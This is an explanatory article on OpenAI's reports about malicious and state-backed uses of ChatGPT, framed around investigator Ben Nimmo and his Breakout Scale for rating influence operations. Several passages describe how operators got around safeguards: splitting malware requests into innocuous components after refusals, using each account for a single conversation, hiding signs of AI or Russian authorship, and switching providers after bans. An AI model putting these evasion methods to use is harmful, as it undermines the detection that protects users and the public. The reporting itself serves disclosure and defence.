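# Ben Nimmo and OpenAI's reports on malicious and state-backed uses of AI

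## Who is Ben Nimmo, and how does he judge an influence operation?

Ben Nimmo is principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The team looks for people who use OpenAI's models to deceive, defraud, hack or harass others, closes their accounts, and publishes reports on what they were doing. Nimmo specialises in influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. In 2020, before joining OpenAI, he proposed the Breakout Scale, which sorts these operations into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI now uses the scale to rate the operations it exposes.

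### Career

Nimmo came to the subject without technical training. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a recorded conversation with the CNN anchor Jim Sciutto, he said that he had studied medieval languages and literature and then worked as a travel writer and journalist. In the Baltic states in the early 2000s, he came across Russian attempts to shape opinion there. From about 2014, as people talked more about social media, he set out to learn how it worked, starting with basic questions such as what a Twitter bot is. He then wrote guides for readers who knew as little as he had. He still describes influence operations in basic terms, as people trying to influence other people, as they have for thousands of years, with a box of technology in between.

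He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. From 2019 to 2021 he was the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses how information spreads online. In September 2019 he identified a Chinese network whose accounts would attack dissidents once and then post four or five pictures of dinners or mountains. He named it Spamouflage because the spam served as camouflage. He then spent three years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, as global lead of threat intelligence.

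Nimmo joined OpenAI in February 2024, the month the company began its public threat reporting. He was still principal investigator in late June 2026, when he and his colleague Albert Zhang took questions at a public event that OpenAI (2026) recorded. There he described his team as a second line of defence. Other teams train the models to refuse requests that are too dangerous to answer, while his team deals with requests that look harmless but may come from a threat actor, meaning the person, company or state body that runs a malicious activity.

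### What counts as an influence operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes by actors who conceal their true identity or intentions. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses a slightly wider definition that includes efforts that rely only partly on covert activity. Neither definition requires an operation to make false claims.

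Nimmo emphasizes that point. At the June event he recalled the pre-AI Russian troll farm, where a couple of hundred people in a room in St Petersburg posed as Americans. Most of what they posted was opinion, such as "this candidate is better than that one". The harm came from the pretence, which created a false appearance of consensus. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT. An American who asks for help with a tweet supporting a candidate is using a writing tool, but someone tied to Chinese law enforcement who asks for nearly the same tweet and has a fake American account post it is interfering in an election. The operator does not have to be foreign. Nimmo also mentioned domestic operations in Rwanda and the Philippines that the team had shut down.

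The two requests are worded much alike, so a blanket refusal would mostly affect innocent users. The investigators therefore look at the user's language and time zone, what else the user has told the model, and where the text later appears. Someone who prompts in Chinese during Beijing office hours, and whose output appears on accounts that pose as Americans and post about only one political topic, is behaving very differently from a voter who can't find the right phrase. The investigators also have to try to disprove their own case by testing whether the user is a real person commenting for his own reasons. They present the evidence internally and need approval before they act, and they drop some cases halfway.

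AI now does much of the first sorting. Nimmo said that investigators once had to search for an exact phrase or image, because a looser search for anything resembling Spamouflage would return around 99% false positives. Now they give AI agents a rough description of the behaviour, and a second check filters out false positives before a person reviews the results.

An influence operation that avoids detection still has to produce material and distribute it to real people in a form they find credible. Language models clearly help with production. Nimmo remembers a Chinese video, supposedly made by Americans, whose title referred to the water of American democracy and the boat of presidential rule. A chatbot would have fixed the English, but it would not have brought the video any viewers.

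His best illustration comes from a Russian operation whose operator asked ChatGPT for a batch of about six tweets on Ukraine. The investigators found the tweets on X, all posted within roughly half a day. The most viewed had 155,000 views and the least viewed had 57. The same model had written both from the same prompt at the same time, but the first was posted by an account with 800,000 followers and the second by one with 800. The larger account had 1,000 times the followers and got about 2,700 times the views, so follower count accounts for most of the gap. This compares only the best and worst tweets of a single batch, and their wording differed. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) draws the same lesson from a wider set of cases, finding that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main driver of engagement and that the use of AI text does not seem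 to have determined it on its own.

### The Breakout Scale

Outside investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve, so its success is hard to judge. In *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Nimmo proposed judging operations only by evidence that anyone can observe and check from the moment a post goes up. He refined the scheme in a 2022 essay for a Carnegie Endowment collection.

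The investigator asks how many communities are exposed to the material and on how many platforms it appears. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people who take their news from a common source. Facebook groups and the readership of a local paper are examples. Platforms include social media, newspapers, broadcasters, the public statements of celebrities and, in rare cases, physical events.

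To illustrate the steps, suppose a town opens a new bridge, and a contractor that lost the bid secretly pays a publicity firm to spread a rumour that the steel is cracking.

| Category | Test | The bridge rumour |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Thirty fake accounts on X post the rumour and repost one another. Nobody else touches it. |
| Two | Several platforms without spread beyond the original community, or one platform and several communities | The firm opens accounts on Facebook and TikTok too, and again only its own accounts share the posts. |
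| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Commuters' groups and opposition voters pass the rumour around on both X and Facebook. |
| Four | Mainstream media report the material uncritically | A regional newspaper runs a story on drivers' fears and embeds two of the fake accounts' posts. |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other person with a large following amplifies it | A candidate for mayor repeats the rumour at a rally. |
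| Six | It causes a concrete effect, or poses a credible risk of one | The transport ministry closes the bridge. |

Breakout happens when real people or media outside the operation pick up its material. Follower counts alone do not establish it. A partisan page may have thousands of followers and still be in Category One because all its readers already agree with it.

An operation reaches Category Four when a newspaper carries its claim to new readers, even without endorsing it. A newspaper that takes the claim at face value also lends it credibility. Nimmo's example is a 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article about the backlash to a Starbucks plan to hire refugees, which embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts. He ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate who repeats a story sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star carries it to people who may not follow the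 news.

An operation can skip categories. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, planted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and hardly anyone noticed, which is Category Two. Then Jeremy Corbyn, the British opposition leader, held up a batch of trade papers it had leaked before the 2019 general election, and the operation went straight to Category Five. Nimmo therefore rates long campaigns moment by moment. "Usually Two, once Five" describes Secondary Infektion better than any single number. He also concludes that investigators should record the habits of operations that keep failing. Earlier work on Secondary Infektion, done while it was getting nowhere, allowed researchers to recognise it when it broke out.

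Category Six, the top category, fits the scale less neatly than the others because it is based on consequences, while the five below it are based on spread. A small operation could therefore reach it without any newspaper coverage. In the 2020 version, an operation belonged there if it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or if it included a call for violence. Read literally, that would include a single fake account with no readers if it called for violence. The 2022 essay fixes this by requiring a credible risk, meaning that the operators show, in specific detail, both the intent and the apparent ability to cause the effect. Organising two hostile groups to protest at the same place and time would qualify, but a vague threat would not.

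Nimmo designed the scale partly to help investigators decide what to do next. They may do better to watch a Category One or Two operation quietly until they are confident about who is behind it. With a Category Three operation, they might warn the platforms but not yet the public, since a careless announcement could produce the press coverage that would raise it to Category Four. Category Five and Six operations usually call for immediate exposure.

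The scale does not measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. The summary of the 2020 paper refers to comparing "probable impact", but by 2022 Nimmo was writing "potential impact", a term he said he had chosen deliberately. He reasons that material can only affect the people it reaches, so if an operation isn't seen, that is good evidence that it failed, though being seen is not enough for it to succeed. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts need not measure any change in the targets' behaviour. This makes the scale usable within days of a discovery, but it also limits what a rating can show. A Category Five rating for the bridge rumour would mean that many residents had a chance to hear it, but someone would have to ask them to learn how many believed it. Even the ministry might close the bridge out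 of caution without believing the rumour.

### The reports

OpenAI's count of the networks it had disrupted and reported passed 40 in October 2025, and the host of the June 2026 event put it at 61. The main reports are these:

- February 2024: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*.
- May 2024: *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*.
- October 2024: *Influence and cyber operations: an update*.
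- February 2025: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*.
- June 2025: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.
- October 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), signed by Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag, Michael Flossman, Nathaniel Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs and Albert Zhang.
- February 2026: the OpenAI update on scams and influence operations, which has no list of authors.
- June 2026: OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, on two clusters of accounts from China (a cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to be run together). Nimmo and Zhang discussed it at the public event later that month.
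- July 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), on a group in Cambodia.
- August 2026: the OpenAI report on a Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank, signed only "OpenAI".
- October 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false fronts, meaning invented journalists, think tanks or outlets. It is not known to carry Nimmo's name.

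The unsigned reports give the company's judgement, which may or may not be Nimmo's own.

Most case studies follow a fixed order. In the signed October 2025 report, the headings are Actor, Behavior, Completions and Impact. Under "Actor", the investigators say whom they banned and how sure they are about who was behind the accounts. Their confidence varies considerably. In one hacking case, the evidence was consistent with North Korean operators, but the investigators declined to make their own attribution. "Behavior" covers how the operation worked, including what its operators did on other platforms, and "Completions" covers the text, images or code they obtained from the model. The August 2026 report replaces these two headings with "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which suits a campaign whose website consisted largely of articles copied from real scholars.

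"Impact" means something different for each kind of case. For hackers, the investigators ask whether the model gave them any ability they could not have found elsewhere. For scams, they often have little evidence beyond the scammers' own boasts about their takings, which the February 2026 report warns are unverified. For influence operations, they count views, followers and reposts, look for press coverage, and then assign a Breakout category.

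That category can change later. In October 2025 Nimmo and his co-authors lowered a Russian operation from Category Three to Category Two, a year after the original rating. They had based that rating largely on the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, a French state agency, and other researchers had since shown that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to put their articles on those sites without the administrators' knowledge.

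## What do the reports show people using ChatGPT for?

OpenAI's investigators could see how the operators wrote the articles, but had to lower that rating because they could not see how the articles had got onto the British websites. A social media company, by contrast, can see the finished post, the account that published it and the people who replied, but not the drafts.

Most of the misuse described in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) happens in the middle of an operation, when the operators have email addresses and social media accounts but have not yet published anything. At that stage they tell a chatbot things they would never put in a post. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that one user, probably in Russia, was writing articles for African news sites and pasted in a manager's edits and feedback. Others have asked for help with staff appraisals, sales pitches and progress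 reports.

### From one account to a cluster

The lead for an investigation can come from OpenAI's own detection systems, another company's tip or a public report. In one case in August 2024, the lead was a Microsoft report on websites run by STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI's investigators looked for ChatGPT accounts connected with those sites and found some.

The investigators then look for more accounts with the same infrastructure, working hours, subjects or habits. When a suspected Chinese hacking group called SweetSpecter sent malicious emails to OpenAI staff, the investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it too.

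The investigators then search the open web for the text that the accounts generated. An exact match shows where the text was posted and often leads them to more accounts. In a campaign supporting Ghana's vice-president before the 2024 presidential election, the operators asked for comments in sets of 30, and the investigators sometimes found all 30 under a single Instagram post. Matching is harder if operators rewrite the text before publishing it. One Iranian operator seems to have done this, and the investigators used OpenAI's models to compare the meaning of the two versions.

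A match shows that an operation exists, but usually not who is paying for it. Investigators attribute operations using the user's language, active hours and other requests, along with any resemblance to earlier operations. They then ban the accounts and share what they know with other companies. In the STORM-2035 case, they found the same operators writing posts for X and Instagram and told Meta, which linked the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign it had caught targeting Scotland in 2021, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

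AI has sped up parts of OpenAI's investigations. Nimmo told reporters in October 2024 that OpenAI's tools had cut some analytical steps "from days down to minutes", and that AI had helped his team discover some of the recent operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024). In the SweetSpecter case, the investigators had ChatGPT translate, sort and summarise the hackers' conversations with it. OpenAI stressed in its report that month that investigations still need intensive human judgement throughout.

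### Posts and comments

Much of the influence work consists of writing short comments in bulk. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that it named Sneer Review. The operators prompted mainly in Chinese and asked for comments in English, Chinese and occasionally Urdu. One account, often opened just for the purpose, would post on TikTok or X, and others from the same operation would reply to make it look like a real conversation. The operators were careless about matching names to languages, and an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu.

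The operation's name comes from its attack on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game, then a long article claiming that it had met a widespread backlash. They also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, with a TikTok video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. The investigators counted 220 comments that the operators had generated for the video. The video displayed 199 comments, so ChatGPT probably wrote most of the shocked reactions that viewers could see.

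The operators then used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their work. It covered the timeline, the platforms they had targeted and how they maintained the accounts, including logging in to each one to check its activity. The investigators could check the review for exaggeration by comparing it with what the accounts had done in public, and the two closely matched. One user also told the model that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI found no independent evidence of this.

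The operators of another Chinese operation in the same report used ChatGPT for what Nimmo, in an NPR story carried by GBH, said "looked like marketing materials". They claimed to run fake social media campaigns and to use social engineering to recruit intelligence sources, but the investigators found only nine X accounts and one website.

Some of the customers for influence campaigns are domestic. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to analyse posts about the country's politics, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. Most of the comments praised President Marcos or attacked his vice-president. The company also used ChatGPT to write pitches for the service.

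### Articles placed in the press

In February 2025 Nimmo and three colleagues described an operation they called Sponsored Discontent, again probably from China. Its operators asked ChatGPT to translate published Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran the results, often on the same day. The articles covered homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and other American problems, and criticised both main US parties. The investigators listed 19 headlines, including several from *La República* in Peru.

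Nearly all the sites credited the articles to the same person, whom some described as the legal representative of a Chinese company. One site labelled its article "patrocinado", meaning sponsored. The operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation, which OpenAI took as a sign that they had paid for publication. If so, they used ChatGPT to produce passable Spanish and paid to have it published. The investigators had not previously seen a Chinese operation place long articles in the Latin American press, and they put this one in Category Four.

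The same accounts also wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. X accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted the comments. The investigators wrote that they might have attributed the whole operation to Spamouflage if they had seen only these comments. A researcher with only the published material would have had little reason to connect insults on X with a Peruvian newspaper's essay on fentanyl in the United States.

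A Russian operation used an invented expert, Dr Manuel Godsin, to get articles onto African news sites. His biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI's investigators could not find him in the university's library or in Norway's national research register. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The user behind some of the articles asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence.

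### Surveillance

Other users wanted help selling or building surveillance tools. The February 2025 report also covers Peer Review, a cluster of accounts probably run from China. The operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the software collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, picked out calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

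A separate account in the cluster debugged code apparently meant to run the tool. The model that the code called most often was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run without Meta seeing how they use it. The investigators found no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and they could not tell whether anyone had deployed it. A sales pitch is much better evidence of what the seller thinks a customer wants than of whether the product works.

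The same problem came up in October 2025, when OpenAI reported on a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs, but not for the system itself. It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the authorities classed as high-risk. Nimmo told Sciutto in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) that such a request offers a rare look at what someone is planning, and also suggests that they haven't built it yet, since people don't usually draw up project plans for a tool they already have. That is a reasonable reading of this request, but it would not hold for the Peer Review pitches, whose writers claimed the software was already in use.

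### Coming back after a ban

Stop News, the Russian operation whose rating OpenAI lowered, came back a year after its first ban. The investigators had found it in 2024 by following up a Meta report. At the time, its operators ran websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa and used DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, to make bright cartoons for their articles. Nimmo thinks the pictures were meant to stop people scrolling. The investigators saw no sign that the operators were trying to fake real events.

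By 2025 the operators had mostly switched from images to video. They gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked it to write a script from it. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each, and then had ChatGPT translate the whole script into French. As far as OpenAI could tell, they used the prompts in another company's video model, which it could not identify. A French caption in one finished video had a spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. The investigators concluded that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

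The accounts' other requests to ChatGPT also affected the attribution of Stop News, which Nimmo explains as the work of a publicity firm with several clients, one of whom pays for geopolitical content. Nearly everything Stop News published followed Kremlin priorities, but the same operators also asked ChatGPT for advertisements for unlicensed online gambling and, earlier, for promotional text for small businesses in north-western Russia. Nimmo warned against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests.

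Another operation, A2Z, switched to a different AI supplier after OpenAI banned it. It mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan, and used OpenAI's models to write biographies for its fake accounts, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies. It had about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. After the ban in June 2024, the accounts OpenAI had identified went quiet for about ten weeks, by Nimmo's recollection, and some then resumed with text from elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught an operation using its models, and OpenAI recognised the same actor. Nimmo said he did not know where the actor had gone after that.

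### China's "cyber special operations"

In the same conversation, Nimmo said that the Chinese operations he had recently caught were smaller than Spamouflage had been. He guessed that their operators had tired of losing a thousand accounts at once. Four months later, OpenAI published a case that makes these small operations look more like the visible parts of a large one.

One ChatGPT account belonged to a user with links to Chinese law enforcement, who treated the model "like a diary", as Lyngaas wrote for CNN in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*. The user repeatedly asked it to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad.

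In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six parts:

1. Post and amplify negative comments about her.
2. Attack her position on immigration, with complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents.
3. Stir up complaints about the cost of living, through fake accounts and co-opted local internet users.
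4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Turn public anger towards American tariffs, and away from China.
6. Spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user returned with a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, now under way. It covered the first five parts but left out Inner Mongolia. According to the status report, the operators had launched several hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

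The investigators found a small number of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. A more idiomatic version appeared with the same memes in November, and one YouTube channel used both versions on the same video. The posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, and hardly anyone saw them. An outsider would have been unlikely to come across such an obscure phrase, which is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge. The refusal achieved little, because the operators went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this only because someone used ChatGPT to improve the wording of the report.

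Most of the status reports concerned dissidents. The investigators checked what they could:

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI's investigators found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian. | Voice of America had reported such posts from August 2023. An X account calling itself his funeral committee posted an obituary that month. |
| Operators built a website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", with personal details of over 20 dissidents. | The phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. |
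| They provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. | X had restricted his account by late November 2025. The investigators could not confirm the reports. |
| They opened fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, to get there first. | Five accounts impersonating Hui Bo all dated from 5 December 2024. |
| They posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, about breaking the law. | They reported no public trace. |
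| They forged papers from a US county court to get a platform to remove content. | They reported no public trace. The user said the attempt was never completed. |

The evidence is uneven. The name of the website is as distinctive as the hashtag, but X might have restricted Hui Bo's account for other reasons. The user is the only source for the operation's scale, including 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that there was evidence of only one ChatGPT account. OpenAI wrote that it could neither prove nor disprove everything the user said. Nimmo was less guarded with reporters, saying, "It's not just digital, it's not just about trolling, it's industrialized," in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to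 discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

The user also described using AI throughout the operations, for monitoring, profiling people, translating and writing posts. According to the user, most of this work used open-weight models that the teams had installed themselves. One monthly report named the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, along with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this either, because it cannot see models running on other people's machines.

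### Scams and hacking

Scams follow the same steps with or without AI, and OpenAI's investigators call them the ping, the zing and the sting. The scammer makes contact, stirs up an emotion such as greed, fear or love, and takes the money. One network, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service on social media to Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them on to Telegram, where scammers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end.

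In another Cambodian scam, targets who joined a WhatsApp investment group saw half a dozen people discussing their trades. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the entire conversation from Chinese at once. One of the people they invited was an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to run them.

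Hackers mostly asked for help with code. A Russian-speaking developer hid malware in a copy of a popular tool for video gamers. The developer used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation, to make one small improvement to the program, then abandoned it and opened another. OpenAI's detection system caught the activity anyway, and the company hosting the code took it down. ChatGPT refused other Russian-speaking hackers' direct requests for malicious programs, so they asked for components that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere.

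In October 2025, after OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, Nimmo and his co-authors wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining novel offensive capability from the company's models. Nimmo described this to Sciutto as "evolution rather than revolution." Operators already had fake accounts and a routine for running them, and they used ChatGPT for the writing.

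The cases mostly support this, but A2Z fits less well. It used AI at nearly every stage, and OpenAI thought an operation of that size would once have needed a large team of trolls. "Novel" is also a demanding standard for hacking, because OpenAI compares the model's help with what a hacker could find in public sources. A hacker still benefits from fixing a program in an hour instead of a day, even if all the code was already online.

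The finding is also limited to OpenAI's own models. An OpenAI official told reporters at the presentation of the February 2026 report that the company knew of no automated attacks using ChatGPT, though some investigations were still open. CyberScoop noted that Chinese hackers had by then reportedly used at least one other American model for heavily automated attacks on businesses and governments.

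## Does AI help covert campaigns reach more people?

In May 2024, when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, Nimmo said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve distribution. Without that, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across". All five operations in OpenAI's report mixed AI-generated text with other material. Nimmo's view had changed little by late 2025.

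He added a warning that operations which "spent years failing to get anywhere can suddenly break out", as Secondary Infektion did in 2019.

In October 2025 Nimmo told reporters that the change was still "evolution, not revolution", as his team had described it a year earlier, but added that "in the world of AI, evolution moves fast" (*‘Evolution, not revolution’*). His examples were a Chinese influence operation that generated its posts with AI instead of writing them by hand, and a scam network that generated its opening text messages the same way. His colleague Michael Flossman told the same reporters that the team had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case it disrupted.

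"Evolution" describes the operators' methods, but a faster version of an old method could still reach many more people. A team that can write ten times as many comments has ten times as many chances for one to catch on. Nimmo's argument about distribution implies that one seldom will. If he is right, the operations that spread furthest should be those with a good route to real readers, however much AI they use. OpenAI's Breakout Scale ratings allow a rough test of this.

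### The ratings

OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table gives the ratings of about a dozen of them. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of OpenAI's ratings are above Two.

| Report | Operation | Category | Main route to an audience |
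|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above Two | Fake accounts and the operators' own websites |
| August 2024 | STORM-2035 (Iran) | Low end of Two | Its own websites and social media accounts |
| October 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | Three, lowered to Two a year later | Its own websites and videos, and articles on British sites |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent (China) | Four | Articles in the Latin American press, probably paid for |
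| June 2025 | STORM-2035 again | One | Fake accounts on X |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | One | Fake social media accounts |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Lower end of Three | A supposed think tank, social media posts and Telegram channels |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | Five | A forged email, then the Peruvian and Polish press |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | Four | Small and medium-sized news outlets |
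| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Two | Batches of social media comments |

The early operations had hardly any audience. IUVM, the Iranian operation in the May 2024 report, had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki, according to The Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024). OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) says the investigators nicknamed the Israeli operation "Zero Zeno" partly because so few people engaged with it.

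The Iranian influence operation STORM-2035 is a small test of whether practice with AI helps. In 2024 its operators used ChatGPT to write long articles and short comments, and most of their posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*. The operators returned in 2025, posing on X as Latinos, among others. Their typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, and OpenAI gave them a lower rating than before.

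The ratings have not risen steadily, although the models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI still placed the Tech and Tariffs campaign in Category One. The three operations that reached Category Four or higher had all got their material into news outlets they did not own, as one would expect from Nimmo's argument.

OpenAI sees the same pattern across all 30 operations, according to Bot Mutiny: those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. But the rating scale produces part of this pattern, because an article in a news outlet can qualify for Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a popular video may stay at Category Two if nobody outside the operation shares it. Stop News's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that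 the media had cited them. More people may well have seen those videos than read some of the articles rated Category Four. To show that press placement reaches more people, OpenAI would need readership figures for the articles, which outsiders seldom have.

The case that spread most widely in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a hoax about a Russian "troll", which OpenAI's models had not written. The post on X looked like an error message from a Russian propaganda account that had run out of ChatGPT credits. It presumably spread so widely because many people already suspected that the accounts they argued with were bots.

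### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that had put much more work into looking respectable than into finding readers. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website dating from February 2025. The site claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and denigrated Western countries.

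OpenAI reviewed 36 articles linked to experts on the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A Migration Policy Institute paper appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Other articles seem to have been originally written in a Slavic language. One refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles.

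The operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise them. They asked in Russian for posts, mostly in English, for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They also generated replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the Institute. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck") that criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries.

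Typical posts got few views, and the Institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels did better, and most had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, citing "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". That rating looks generous, because the Telegram figures are the only large numbers OpenAI gave, and under Nimmo's scale follower counts alone do not establish breakout.

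Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, agreed that the reach was modest but thought the infrastructure notable. Brandt once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Institute had listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the Institute. Brandt thought AI let the operators promote it in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. She said AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations, a view close to what Nimmo had said a year earlier.

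The Institute disputed *Le Monde*'s coverage of the case in an unsigned statement. The website had claimed that UNICEF was a partner, which UNICEF denied, and the statement did not address that denial. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the Institute at conferences, but could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia.

### Dark Clark

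Six weeks later OpenAI reported on another research organisation run from Russia, this time with real researchers. The Social Research Center said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. The Russian operators used this persona to hire, pay and direct staff in Latin America, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the Center, many of them containing original research.

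The staff apparently did not know whom they worked for and did their research in good faith. OpenAI learned how the Center worked because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. These reports covered wages, hiring and firing, so the investigators concluded that the operators probably controlled the Center. Johnson reported that OpenAI called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted.

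The operators mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government denied it. In another fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

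The Category Five rating comes from a different episode. The operators reported that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education directorate. In the email, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for leading a drive for independence before and during the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

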